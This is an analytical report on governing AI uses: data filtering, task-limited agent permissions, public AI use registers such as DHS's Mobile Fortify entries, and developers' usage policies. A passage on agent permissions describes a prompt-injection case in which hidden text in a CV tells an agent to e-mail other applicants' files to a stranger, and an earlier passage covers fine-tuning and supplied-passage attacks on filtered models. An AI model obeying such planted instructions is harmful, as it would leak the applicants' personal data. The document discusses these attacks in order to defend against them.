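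Filtering looks far weaker in this experiment than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, where it withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. But the two experiments judged an attack's success differently. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker had to match an unfiltered model at predicting the text of medical papers, which a model can probably do partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and tested their answers to questions about a narrower subject. A developer couldn't use either figure to estimate how much fine-tuning a frontier model could withstand.

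Filtering can also be bypassed without fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. No defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

Even perfect data filtering would limit a model by subject rather than by purpose. A model without knowledge of dangerous viruses is less useful both to someone planning an attack and to someone developing a vaccine.

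### Permissions limited to a task for AI agents

AI agents can look up information they weren't trained on, so their tools matter as much as their training. A deployer can limit an agent's access to what its current task requires and have separate software check every action before it happens. This resembles Byun and colleagues' idea of registering a program for one purpose, except that the permissions last for one task.

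Take an employer with 200 job applications who wants an agent to convert the CVs into a standard format. The permissions might be:

- read the folder of applications, but no other personnel files
- write to one spreadsheet
- send no e-mails and open no websites
- lose all access when the spreadsheet is complete.

If one CV contains hidden text telling the agent to e-mail the other applications to a stranger, the model might follow this instruction, but the checking software would still block the e-mail because the task doesn't need one. The protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so fine-tuning the model would not remove it unless the attacker could also change the checking software.

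It is harder to control where data can go after an agent has read it. An older method for ordinary programs, by Hayati and Abadi, offers a model. As Tschantz and colleagues describe it, programmers label each input and each piece of code with a purpose, and the system rejects any program in which data could flow to code with a different purpose. People still have to label the code, and the labels apply regardless of the circumstances in which it runs.

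Permissions can also vary with the user. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep hazardous knowledge out of a model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of that knowledge. A vaccine researcher could then use the same model as other customers but do work that they couldn't. This works only if the provider keeps control of the model and the database, so it doesn't help once the weights are public.

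An underspecified task weakens all of these methods. An agent that a manager tells to "fill the vacancy" may reasonably need access to the applications, the web, a calendar and e-mail, and permissions that broad exclude little. If a model infers the permissions from the request, it has to guess what the manager meant, as a programmer does with a vague requirement.

### Which conditions each method can fix

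The methods cover different parts of a use description, so a deployer may need several of them.

| Method | What it can fix | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based access control | Which data the system releases for each declared purpose | Whether the declaration is true |
| Auditing against a plan | Which recorded actions fit a purpose | The motive, if two purposes call for the same actions |
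| Blocked tasks and filtered training data | Which tasks or subjects a model handles well | Who is using the model, and why |
| Task-limited permissions for agents | Which data and tools an agent can reach, and for how long | What people do with its output |

Some of the unexamined uses in earlier cases would have been easy to block. US Customs and Border Protection could have set its face-matching service to accept photographs only from cameras at ports of entry. Someone would then have had to change that setting to connect a phone app for street scans. But the Department of Homeland Security controlled both the service and the app, so, like the Delhi Police, it could have authorised the change itself.

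None of the four methods can control the decision made with the output. The employer's agent might read only the permitted folder, fill in the spreadsheet and stop. A manager could then sort the rows by university and reject everyone below the tenth row, and the agent's log would be the same as if the manager had read every application.

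## Public registers of AI uses

Technical limits cannot control what a manager does with a spreadsheet, so some governments require their agencies to publish a list of their AI uses, called a use-case register. An entry normally names the organisation and the system, describes the task and reports what the organisation has done about the risks.

A register can make it harder for officials to extend an approval to uses it wasn't meant to cover. If they have to write the entry before they start using the system, they must change or contradict it to use the system differently later. If the entry is public, journalists, campaigners and the people affected can compare it with what officials do. Neither safeguard works if the entry only repeats a capability requirement such as "identify persons from images".

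### The US federal inventory

An executive order first required US agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020, and Congress made this a legal requirement two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, sets the details, most recently in an April 2025 memo. According to OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies must, with limited exceptions, list their uses every year and post all publicly releasable ones on their websites in a machine-readable file.

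The lists for 2025 contain 3,611 entries, up 105 per cent from 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Other counts, including FedScoop's, start from a 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the increase about 70 per cent. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which is more than a quarter of the total increase when measured from the higher 2024 figure. NASA told reporters that it had started to include research projects and that its actual use of AI had not changed much (FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

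The most important field in an entry is the "high-impact" label. Under the 2025 memo, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain kinds of use qualify, including many in law enforcement and many that rely on biometrics. The label brings several duties:

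- test the system before using it, and assess its likely impact
- monitor it for harm
- train the staff who operate it
- have a fail-safe that limits serious harm
- let people appeal, and let users send feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact entries, or 12 per cent of the total.

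### The entries for Mobile Fortify

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its 2025 list on 28 January 2026. It included two entries for the street-scanning app Mobile Fortify, one from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and one from Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The table compares the ICE entry with the parts of a use description.

| Condition | What ICE wrote |
|---|---|
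| Who operates the system | ICE officers and agents use the app, and CBP runs the matching models |
| On whom | "Individuals" |
| Input data | Faces, fingerprints and photographs of identity documents |
| Reference data | "Existing records" in government biometric systems |
| Setting | "In the field" |
| Decision | Support for immigration enforcement, investigations and victim protection |

ICE's entry describes the equipment precisely but is vague about the people the app is used on. Nothing in it would exclude protesters, citizens or teenagers, so ICE could greatly expand its use of the app without changing the entry.

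Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* describes the entries as the first official confirmation that the app relies on technology from NEC, a Japanese company. The entries also helped settle what DHS had meant by "verify", because ICE wrote that the software returns "possible matches", which describes a one-to-many search.

ICE also disclosed that it had labelled the app "deployed" and high-impact while testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, the fail-safe and the appeal process were still in progress. It had not yet identified any potential impacts. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* relays WIRED's finding that CBP reported "sufficient monitoring protocols" for the same app. A joint entry might have hidden this difference between the agencies.

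The entries did not explain how the linked systems work together, so Biometric Update had to work this out by comparing several entries. The entries for CBP's traveller systems focus on borders and airports, but these systems also do the matching for street scans. DHS did not describe anywhere how a street scan might affect a person's trusted-traveller status. Nicole Cleland lost her Global Entry membership three days after an agent recognised her, and she could not have found out from the inventory whether the two events were connected.

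The entries also came too late to specify the app's use before it began. ICE gave the start date as 20 May 2025, eight months before the entries were published. A long government shutdown had delayed the lists, but even the original deadline of 2 December was more than six months after the start. DHS left the app out when it updated its public list in July 2025, though the rules may have allowed this because the update revised the 2024 list. An annual list can therefore do little to record a use before it begins.

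### The "principal basis" test

An agency can decide that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact does not meet the definition. DHS's own chief AI officer makes that decision for the department, according to the glossary of DHS AI Explorer, a tool for searching the entries. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, found that of the 238 DHS entries in January, 55 were high-impact, 134 were not, and DHS had exempted another 49 in this way. Across the whole government, agencies exempted 110.

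One of the 49 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS reasoned that ELITE only outputs "normalized address data", which is not the principal basis for any decision. But 404 Media had obtained a user guide for ELITE. Hendrix recounts that the guide describes a map agents can use to pick neighbourhoods to raid, showing potential deportation targets and a score for how reliable each address is. Outsiders could dispute DHS's reasoning because DHS had published it and somebody had leaked the guide.

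Froude (2026) argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that DHS relies on a fallacy when it avoids the high-risk category by pointing out that a human reviews the output. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The earlier rules were closer to this second test, because they covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome.

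Officials consult software before nearly every decision, so a rule that covered all of it would impose the full set of duties on ordinary search tools. The narrower test avoids this, but it also exempts tools that strongly influence decisions. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The European Commission's draft guidelines treat tools that rank applicants the opposite way.

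Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 lists. Under the new wording, agencies kept the stricter label on 175 uses, or 85 per cent of those that had it before, and removed it from 32. For more than half of the removals, they said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

### Uses missing from the public list

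DHS says that its inventory covers "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses. Three advocacy groups reported in 2026 that DHS kept more than 60 other uses on an internal list, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*. If so, DHS had become more secretive since December 2024, when it said that its public list included every use covered by OMB's rules at the time and that it could disclose at least some information about each one (DHS, 2024).

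Other gaps result from official policy. The consolidated inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The Justice Department withheld some information, citing "recognized information sharing restrictions", as quoted in FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*.

A leaked document gives some idea of how much more an internal list can contain. Biometric Update's *Leaked ICE inventory maps sprawling surveillance and analytics ecosystem* describes 12 pages from May 2024 that name 115 systems available to ICE investigators, with short notes on what each is for and how to request access. Many are ordinary databases rather than AI, so the total cannot be compared with the public total. But an investigator could see from the document how to use a telephone number from one system in the next, a kind of connection that the public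 entries leave out.

### Changes after publication

DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline for safeguards. It filled in most of the missing risk information. It also made changes that are harder to explain, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026):

- CBP removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers, gave no reason and erased the risk information it had previously published.
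- ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although the tool had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted every safeguard field. All of them had read "in-progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The January list had shown it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised one screening tool to high-impact and added details of its safeguards, but marked an appeal process as not applicable.

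Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, told FedScoop that the file "gets thinner" once DHS decides that a system carries less risk. He praised the upgrade and the translation entry, which listed the supplier, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them.

ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One, in use since February 2019, scored immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. The other used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score people applying to work at ICE and lasted about six months. Publicity may have contributed to the retirements, but DHS gave FedScoop no explanation, and poor performance could also explain them.

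### Audits of completeness and accuracy

The early federal lists were poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 20 agencies in 2023 and found that five were comprehensive and 15 were incomplete or inaccurate, according to the summary in Sumability's *Federal Agencies Lagging in AI Management and Transparency*. In a separate audit, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security did not check whether its entries were really AI. One of the two cybersecurity uses listed at the time was not AI. The Justice Department's list grew from 15 entries in 2023 to 241 a year later, based on the percentage given in its *AI Inventory*. New technology probably does not account for all of that growth.

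The lists now contain far more entries, but the information about risk is still incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required details on safeguards. Hendrix reports that the risk fields in DHS's January list were more than 80 per cent empty, but 183 of the 238 entries did not have the high-impact label and so did not need most of those fields. Brookings' figure is more damaging because it counts only uses for which the details were required.

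Entries can also be complete but misleading. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that the descriptions of at least 58 projects on an earlier DHS list mentioned automation, but DHS had marked only one as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention.

GAO found in February that the January 2026 list contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. The apparent conflict may arise partly because each was checking something different. An agency that writes "in-progress" has filled in the field but told readers almost nothing about how the tool performs.

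### The EU database

The EU AI Act creates a database of AI systems intended for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and border control. Providers must register a system, with a description of its intended purpose, before putting it on the market, and must keep the entry up to date. Public authorities that deploy such a system must also register their use, and may not use a system that its provider has not registered. Most private deployers have no such duty, so the database would include a tool for ranking job applicants but not the private employers that buy it.

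This improves on the American inventory because registration comes before use, but it is weaker for the uses that cause most concern. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read, and the entries there omit some details, including the description of input data. If a European border agency deployed something like Mobile Fortify, a regulator could look up its entry, but a journalist would have no official record to compare with how the agency used it.

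Providers must also register Annex III systems that they judge not to be high-risk. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty as part of the 2026 amendment to the Act, but Parliament and the member states kept it and reduced the information that providers have to supply. Even a short entry is useful, because a provider that exempts itself escapes most other duties, and without the entry neither regulators nor rivals would know about the exemption. The American list of 110 exempted uses serves much the same purpose.

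The high-risk duties for Annex III start only in December 2027, so nobody can yet say how complete the database will be.

### The Dutch and British registers

Experience in two European countries suggests that agencies are slow to register their systems unless someone makes them. The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after tax officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The register includes simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and no general law requires agencies to use it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had disclosed 433 AI systems to it, but only 5 per cent of these were in the register. Some of the 433 were experiments or minor office tools, but the auditors found that organisations had not assessed the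 risks of more than half of the systems.

Britain has a standard form on which public bodies explain an algorithmic tool, why they use it and how it affects decisions. The government made the form compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it had published 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The register has grown since.

The British form includes questions about how officials use the output and what part people play in the decision. These questions come closer to describing a use than the American fields do, and ICE would have found it harder to answer them with "in the field".

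### What to record for a frontier model

All these registers rest on the assumption that a system has a fairly small number of uses. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI entries at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. But agencies record only a small part of what staff do with such tools. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. DHS puts common commercial products on a separate list, with the number of licences. Neither list would record that a manager had pasted 200 CVs into a chatbot.

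A register could record models, deployments or high-stakes uses. The table shows how each would deal with two ways of choosing staff.

| What the register lists | ICE's tool for scoring applicants with GPT-4 | A manager who pastes CVs into a staff chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Models, with their developers, capabilities and safety tests | Missing, though GPT-4 is listed | Missing, though the chatbot's model is listed |
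| Deployments, meaning each organisation's systems and who may use them | Listed as a hiring tool | Listed only as a chatbot for staff |
| High-stakes uses, whatever the software | Listed | Listed if the manager recognises the use and reports it |

A register of models costs the least to run, because few companies develop frontier models. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large models in the United States, so that the government would know which ones exist and what they can do. The EU has a version of this, in which developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission must publish a list of those that pose systemic risk. Such a list can help a government respond to a dangerous capability, but it does little about unexamined uses because it describes only capabilities.

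A register of deployments would work reasonably well for products built for one job, but badly for general assistants, because an entry such as "help staff with office work" is another broad capability requirement. Requiring organisations to list every task would produce thousands of trivial entries and make the few important ones hard to find.

Registering high-stakes uses seems the most promising approach. Each entry would begin with the decision, such as choosing whom to interview, and list the model as a detail, so an agency that replaced GPT-4 with another model would update one line. However, somebody has to notice the use before it can be registered. A manager may not realise that asking an assistant for "the best five" applicants counts as a high-stakes use, or that an AI agent has ranked the applicants at all. An organisation could reduce this problem by telling staff which decisions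 need an entry before they use a general assistant for them, and by checking a sample of its logs.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Registers take work, and some agencies have much more to report than others. In 2025, large US agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, while small agencies reported an average of five. Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report or in how much detail. Requiring full entries only for high-stakes uses would cut much of the work, since only 445 of the 3,611 federal entries are labeled high-impact. But this would give agencies a stronger reason to avoid the label, so they should still have to publish a line or two about each use they exempt, as providers in Europe will have to.

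Police and border agencies object that publication could help people evade them. That is a fair reason to withhold a threshold or a camera's location, but not to hide the existence of a whole system. DHS's 2024 statement shows that an agency with many sensitive uses could disclose something about each. Knowing that NEC supplied the software, for example, does not help anyone avoid a face scan. Only certain officials can read a closed section like the EU's, so it is better than no record only if they have the time and the will to compare its entries with how the systems are used.

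The objection about box-ticking is the hardest to answer. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned after the July revision that the inventory should not be "a box-checking exercise just to make OMB happy". Some remedies are easy. OMB could require a written reason for every downgrade or deletion, keep earlier versions online and insist on a permanent number for each use, which it already requires but not every agency maintains. Reporters noticed the July erasures because they could compare the new list with January's, and a permanent public history would let anyone do the same.

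These registers do not let anyone outside an agency refuse a use. OMB told agencies to stop high-impact uses that missed the April deadline, but agencies report on their own compliance, and DHS published nothing on many of its unfinished safeguards until July. A fuller entry for Mobile Fortify would have forced a new decision only if ICE had needed someone else's agreement to change the entry.

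## Usage policies of AI model developers

A public register can only describe what agencies do with a model. The model's developer can also set conditions on its use, because customers have to accept the developer's usage policy to get access.

### Four policies on the same three uses

The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers an open-weight model. The entries give each company's general rule and omit any exceptions.

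| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying or tracking people | No tracking "without that person's consent", including by face recognition | No "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", and no face databases without consent | No tracking or monitoring "without their consent" | No inferring a person's identity without a legal right to do so |
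| Deciding on credit or jobs | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation | No automation of "high-stakes actions" without "human review" | No automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights "without human supervision" | No discrimination or other "unlawful or harmful conduct" |
| Weapons | No designing, making or operating them, including "targeting" | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" | No clause on weapons, only on violence and illegal acts | No "military, warfare" uses and no weapon development |

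### Consent, human review and "mass" surveillance

Google's policy forbids tracking people without their consent but does not specify what counts as consent. A shop that films its customers could ask each of them to agree, or it could put up a sign and treat everyone who walks in as having consented. Elsewhere, the policy forbids using biometrics "without legally-required consent", which is a weaker rule because the law often does not require the police to ask. It is also unclear whether identifying someone once, as immigration agents do with Mobile Fortify, counts as tracking. Anthropic's policy avoids this ambiguity by naming face recognition as an example of what it forbids.

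OpenAI's rule on public spaces covers only "real-time" identification. It would not apply to police who film a protest and identify people from the footage that evening, although they would still need OpenAI's approval under a separate rule on law enforcement. Meta's rule depends on local law, so it may allow a use in one country and forbid it in another.

The phrase "human review" is just as open to interpretation. A manager who asks a chatbot to pick the best five of 200 job applicants might read those five CVs and invite those people to interview. That arguably counts as review under OpenAI's policy and supervision under Google's, even though nobody has looked at the other 195. Anthropic, by contrast, lists ranking candidates as a high-risk use and requires a reviewer with relevant training or experience and the authority to change the result. The employer must also tell applicants that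 it used AI. But the word "meaningfully" in Anthropic's policy is vague, and the company exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. A manager who asked for a paragraph on each candidate's strengths instead of a ranking could try to claim that exemption.

OpenAI's policy also contains two rules that are hard to reconcile. One forbids evaluating people based on "personal traits", which would rule out most uses in hiring if taken literally. The other, on high-stakes actions, implies that employers may use OpenAI's models for hiring if a person reviews the outcome. OpenAI probably aims the first rule at social scoring, which it gives as an example.

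For government customers, OpenAI has added Principles for National Security Partnerships, which exclude "mass domestic surveillance". OpenAI defines this as "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, whereas most people would take "mass" to refer to the number of people under surveillance. A programme that covered a whole city might therefore fall outside the definition if a law authorised it and set some limits. The definition also includes using AI to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights, however few people are targeted.

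None of the four companies prohibits all use in hiring. This may matter in Europe because the European Commission's draft guidelines treat usage policies as evidence of a system's intended purpose. Anthropic's policy lists ranking candidates as a use allowed with review, which arguably makes hiring part of its assistant's intended purpose. If so, Anthropic would have a provider's duties from December 2027. Under the same guidelines, a company that markets its assistant for any task would not avoid these duties by wording its policy more vaguely.

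### How OpenAI and Google changed their rules

OpenAI publishes a list of revisions to its usage policies since February 2021. In the early years, developers had to submit their applications for review, and the rules were so detailed that one revision clarified a ban on generators of tweets and Instagram posts. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. Two weeks later, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and began to rely on monitoring. These changes ended something like a private register of use cases, which had let OpenAI refuse a use in advance.

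OpenAI made the best-known revision on 10 January 2024. Until then, its policy had banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the new version still banned harming people, for example by developing or using weapons, but dropped the general ban on military uses. OpenAI's list of revisions describes the change as making the policy clearer and giving more specific guidance for each service, without mentioning the military.

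An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that a principle such as "Don't harm others" is broad but easy to grasp. OpenAI also wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the US military's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, thought the policy's new wording put flexibility and legality ahead of safety. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, thought it allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as the product did not directly involve weapons.

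OpenAI's old ban on military use was clear but crude, covering a soldier's paperwork as well as a missile. The Intercept found signs that US military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. In 2023, OpenAI declined to say whether it would enforce the ban. Clearer wording could not have kept the ban in place, because OpenAI could change its own policy.

In Delhi and on US streets, the deployer extended a system beyond its originally intended use. In OpenAI's case, the provider changed the permitted uses, so customers who wanted to use its models for military purposes gained permission without changing anything themselves. OpenAI made a new decision, but without the public discussion that Koops considers missing in cases of function creep.

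Google made a similar change in February 2025, though to its own principles rather than its rules for customers. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets, Google had promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons meant to hurt people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC objects that the new wording is vague enough to allow both weapons and surveillance.

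Revisions can also tighten the rules. The latest version of OpenAI's *Usage policies*, published on 21 October 2026 and in force 30 days later, requires the company's approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement purposes. Its clause on human review now refers to "actions", which include transactions and submissions, whereas the previous version, from October 2025, forbade automating "high-stakes decisions". The new wording suits AI agents, which may file a form or move money without anyone thinking of it as a decision.

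### Exceptions for government customers

A developer can also exempt particular customers without changing its public rules, as Meta did in November 2024. In Clegg (2024), *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Meta's president of global affairs announced that the company was making its Llama models available to US defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril. One contractor, Scale AI, was adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

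Clegg did not mention that Meta's policy banned military uses. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* still contains the ban, as does the policy for the later Llama 4. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and others whose use it prohibits to email a request, which it considers case by case. An outsider reading the policy therefore can't tell which military users have permission, or for what.

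*Expanding access to Claude for government*, a 2024 announcement, described Anthropic's first exceptions to its usage policy. The company allowed selected agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law authorised it, for example to fight human trafficking, to uncover secret attempts at influence or sabotage, or to get early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons, and limited the exceptions to models at the second level of its safety scale.

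Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) already contained a general clause permitting contracts with modified use restrictions for government customers. Under the current version, Anthropic may adapt the restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The current wording does not limit what an exception may cover, and in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over terms of this kind.

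OpenAI's exceptions are narrower as written. Each applies "only to the approved partner, use, and conditions". If the written terms were detailed enough, approving an exception would amount to approving a full use description. But OpenAI's principles for government work leave much unspecified. They do not rule out helping to select military targets, and they require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force but not human approval of every action. People must instead make informed choices beforehand about the type of target, the area and the duration, and two officers could easily disagree about how broad those choices may be.

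### How developers enforce their policies

The process is similar at most companies that run models on their own servers:

1. The customer accepts terms that include the usage policy. Open-weight developers can do this through the licence, as in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, which requires users to follow a separate policy.
2. Software checks what users send and what the model produces. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (models trained to recognise violations), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching. The company also takes reports from users.
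3. The software may block an answer at once. Anthropic points out that a block does not prove that the user broke a rule.
4. Staff review some of the flagged accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance.
5. The company warns the user, limits the account, or suspends or closes it. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones.
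6. The user can appeal.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, describes a similar mix of automated checks and human review.

Developers can detect violations of their usage policies most easily when users reveal their purpose in what they type. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts connected with Chinese police, dating scams and covert propaganda, some of it meant to discredit Japan's prime minister (Reuters, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*, 2026). A classifier has less evidence when an employer ranks applicants. It may recognise that the employer is ranking CVs, but whether this breaks the rule against doing so without human review depends on what the employer does next.

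### What developers cannot see

A developer rarely sees what decision someone makes with a model's output. A loan officer at a bank can paste an application into a chatbot, get an assessment and refuse the loan in another program. The developer would have the same record whether the officer had studied the assessment for an hour or copied it unread.

When a reseller provides access to a model, the developer may not know who the customer is. Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who reach its models through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and forbids unauthorised resale. OpenAI now requires advance approval for any service that gives others direct access to its models. A company that only builds OpenAI's models into its own application does not need this approval, so OpenAI may know who the company is but know little about the people using the application.

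Government customers may run a model on a closed network. OpenAI acknowledges that it may have a limited view of "highly sensitive environments". It suggests that government oversight officials should be able to check how the model is used, with audit logs or misuse-detection software where the risk warrants it. This moves the checking to another part of the customer's government, which can work if those officials are independent of the agency that runs the model.

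Developers cannot see how people use a model after downloading its weights. Meta confirms that it cannot view the inputs or outputs of downloaded models. It can still sue a company that breaks the Llama licence, but only after someone reports the breach.

Meta has since released a model with almost no restrictions to enforce. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for an open-weight model from August 2026, the model runs on consumer hardware without a network connection. Meta lists as out of scope only uses that break the law or the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that does not restrict what people use the software for. The card also refers to a usage policy, but the licence does not require users to follow it. A defence contractor that needed an exception for Llama 4 can therefore download Muse Glimmer without an exception. Meta considers the model less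 capable than its frontier models and rated its risks as moderate or lower, which makes the loose terms easier to defend.

### What developers publish about enforcement

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) reports on the policies of ten leading developers in 2023. All ten published what they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when they did so. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all describe their enforcement methods at least briefly. Explanations to users have been slower to improve. Anthropic did not promise to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns until June 2026, after a backlash, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

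Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January and July 2026 editions of the same page report 1.45 million for the second half of 2025 and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. More customers, more abuse or better detection could each explain part of the rise. The later totals also include bans for breaching Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on supported countries, whereas the first edition mentioned only the usage policy.

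Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent of appeals, compared with 3 per cent (1,700 of 52,000) in the previous half-year. The company's software may have made more mistakes, or more of the people with good grounds may have appealed. The true error rate can't be calculated from these figures because most banned users never appeal, and a spammer who knows the ban was correct has little reason to.

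The totals aren't broken down by rule, so they don't show whether Anthropic has ever banned an employer for ranking applicants without review. The most specific figures are for child abuse material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, 12,614 of them from matching hashes of known images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the same period. A known illegal image breaks the rules whoever uploads it, so the developer doesn't need to know anything else about the use. But in hiring, lending and tracking, the same text can come from a permitted use or a forbidden one.

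### Wider access for vetted customers

Anthropic's policy allows people to use a model to find a way into a company's network only if the owner has authorised it. The request may look identical with or without authorisation, so safeguards strict enough to stop a criminal will also stop some security engineers who have permission. Questions about dangerous viruses raise the same problem.

Anthropic lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own eligibility criteria. This resembles O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion to give only trusted users access to hazardous knowledge. Verification establishes who operates the system, which automated checks can't determine, and partly establishes the purpose by limiting the wider access to a field of work.

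Approving a customer for security research does not determine which networks the customer will test. An approved engineer could use the model to attack a system without its owner's permission, or a thief could take over the account and do the same. The usage policy would still forbid the attack, but the software that might have blocked it is more permissive for approved accounts. To approve the specific use as well as the user, a developer would need to know the project, the target and who authorised the work, and to ask again when any of these changed.

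OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions come closer to this because they cover a named partner, a use and its conditions. Reviewing each case takes staff and time, and OpenAI stopped reviewing ordinary applications in advance in 2022. Case-by-case review seems realistic for a few hundred sensitive projects, but not for every company that wants to use a model.

### Whether companies should set these limits

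OpenAI itself makes the main objection in its principles for government work, arguing that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but they have no such power over a company's policy team. A company may also know too little about an operation to judge it, and its terms could prevent an agency that has come to rely on its model from doing something the law allows. Clegg likewise holds countries that use AI in national security responsible for using it ethically and lawfully.

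OpenAI keeps some limits on government use because, it argues, powerful AI could help any government escape the checks on its power, and existing laws may not anticipate this. It also argues that in some cases the law may need to change before an agency can appropriately use the technology. Developers also know how often their models make mistakes, which gives them a practical reason to refuse some uses. In 2024, Khlaaf's main worry about military use was that language models were too inaccurate and biased.

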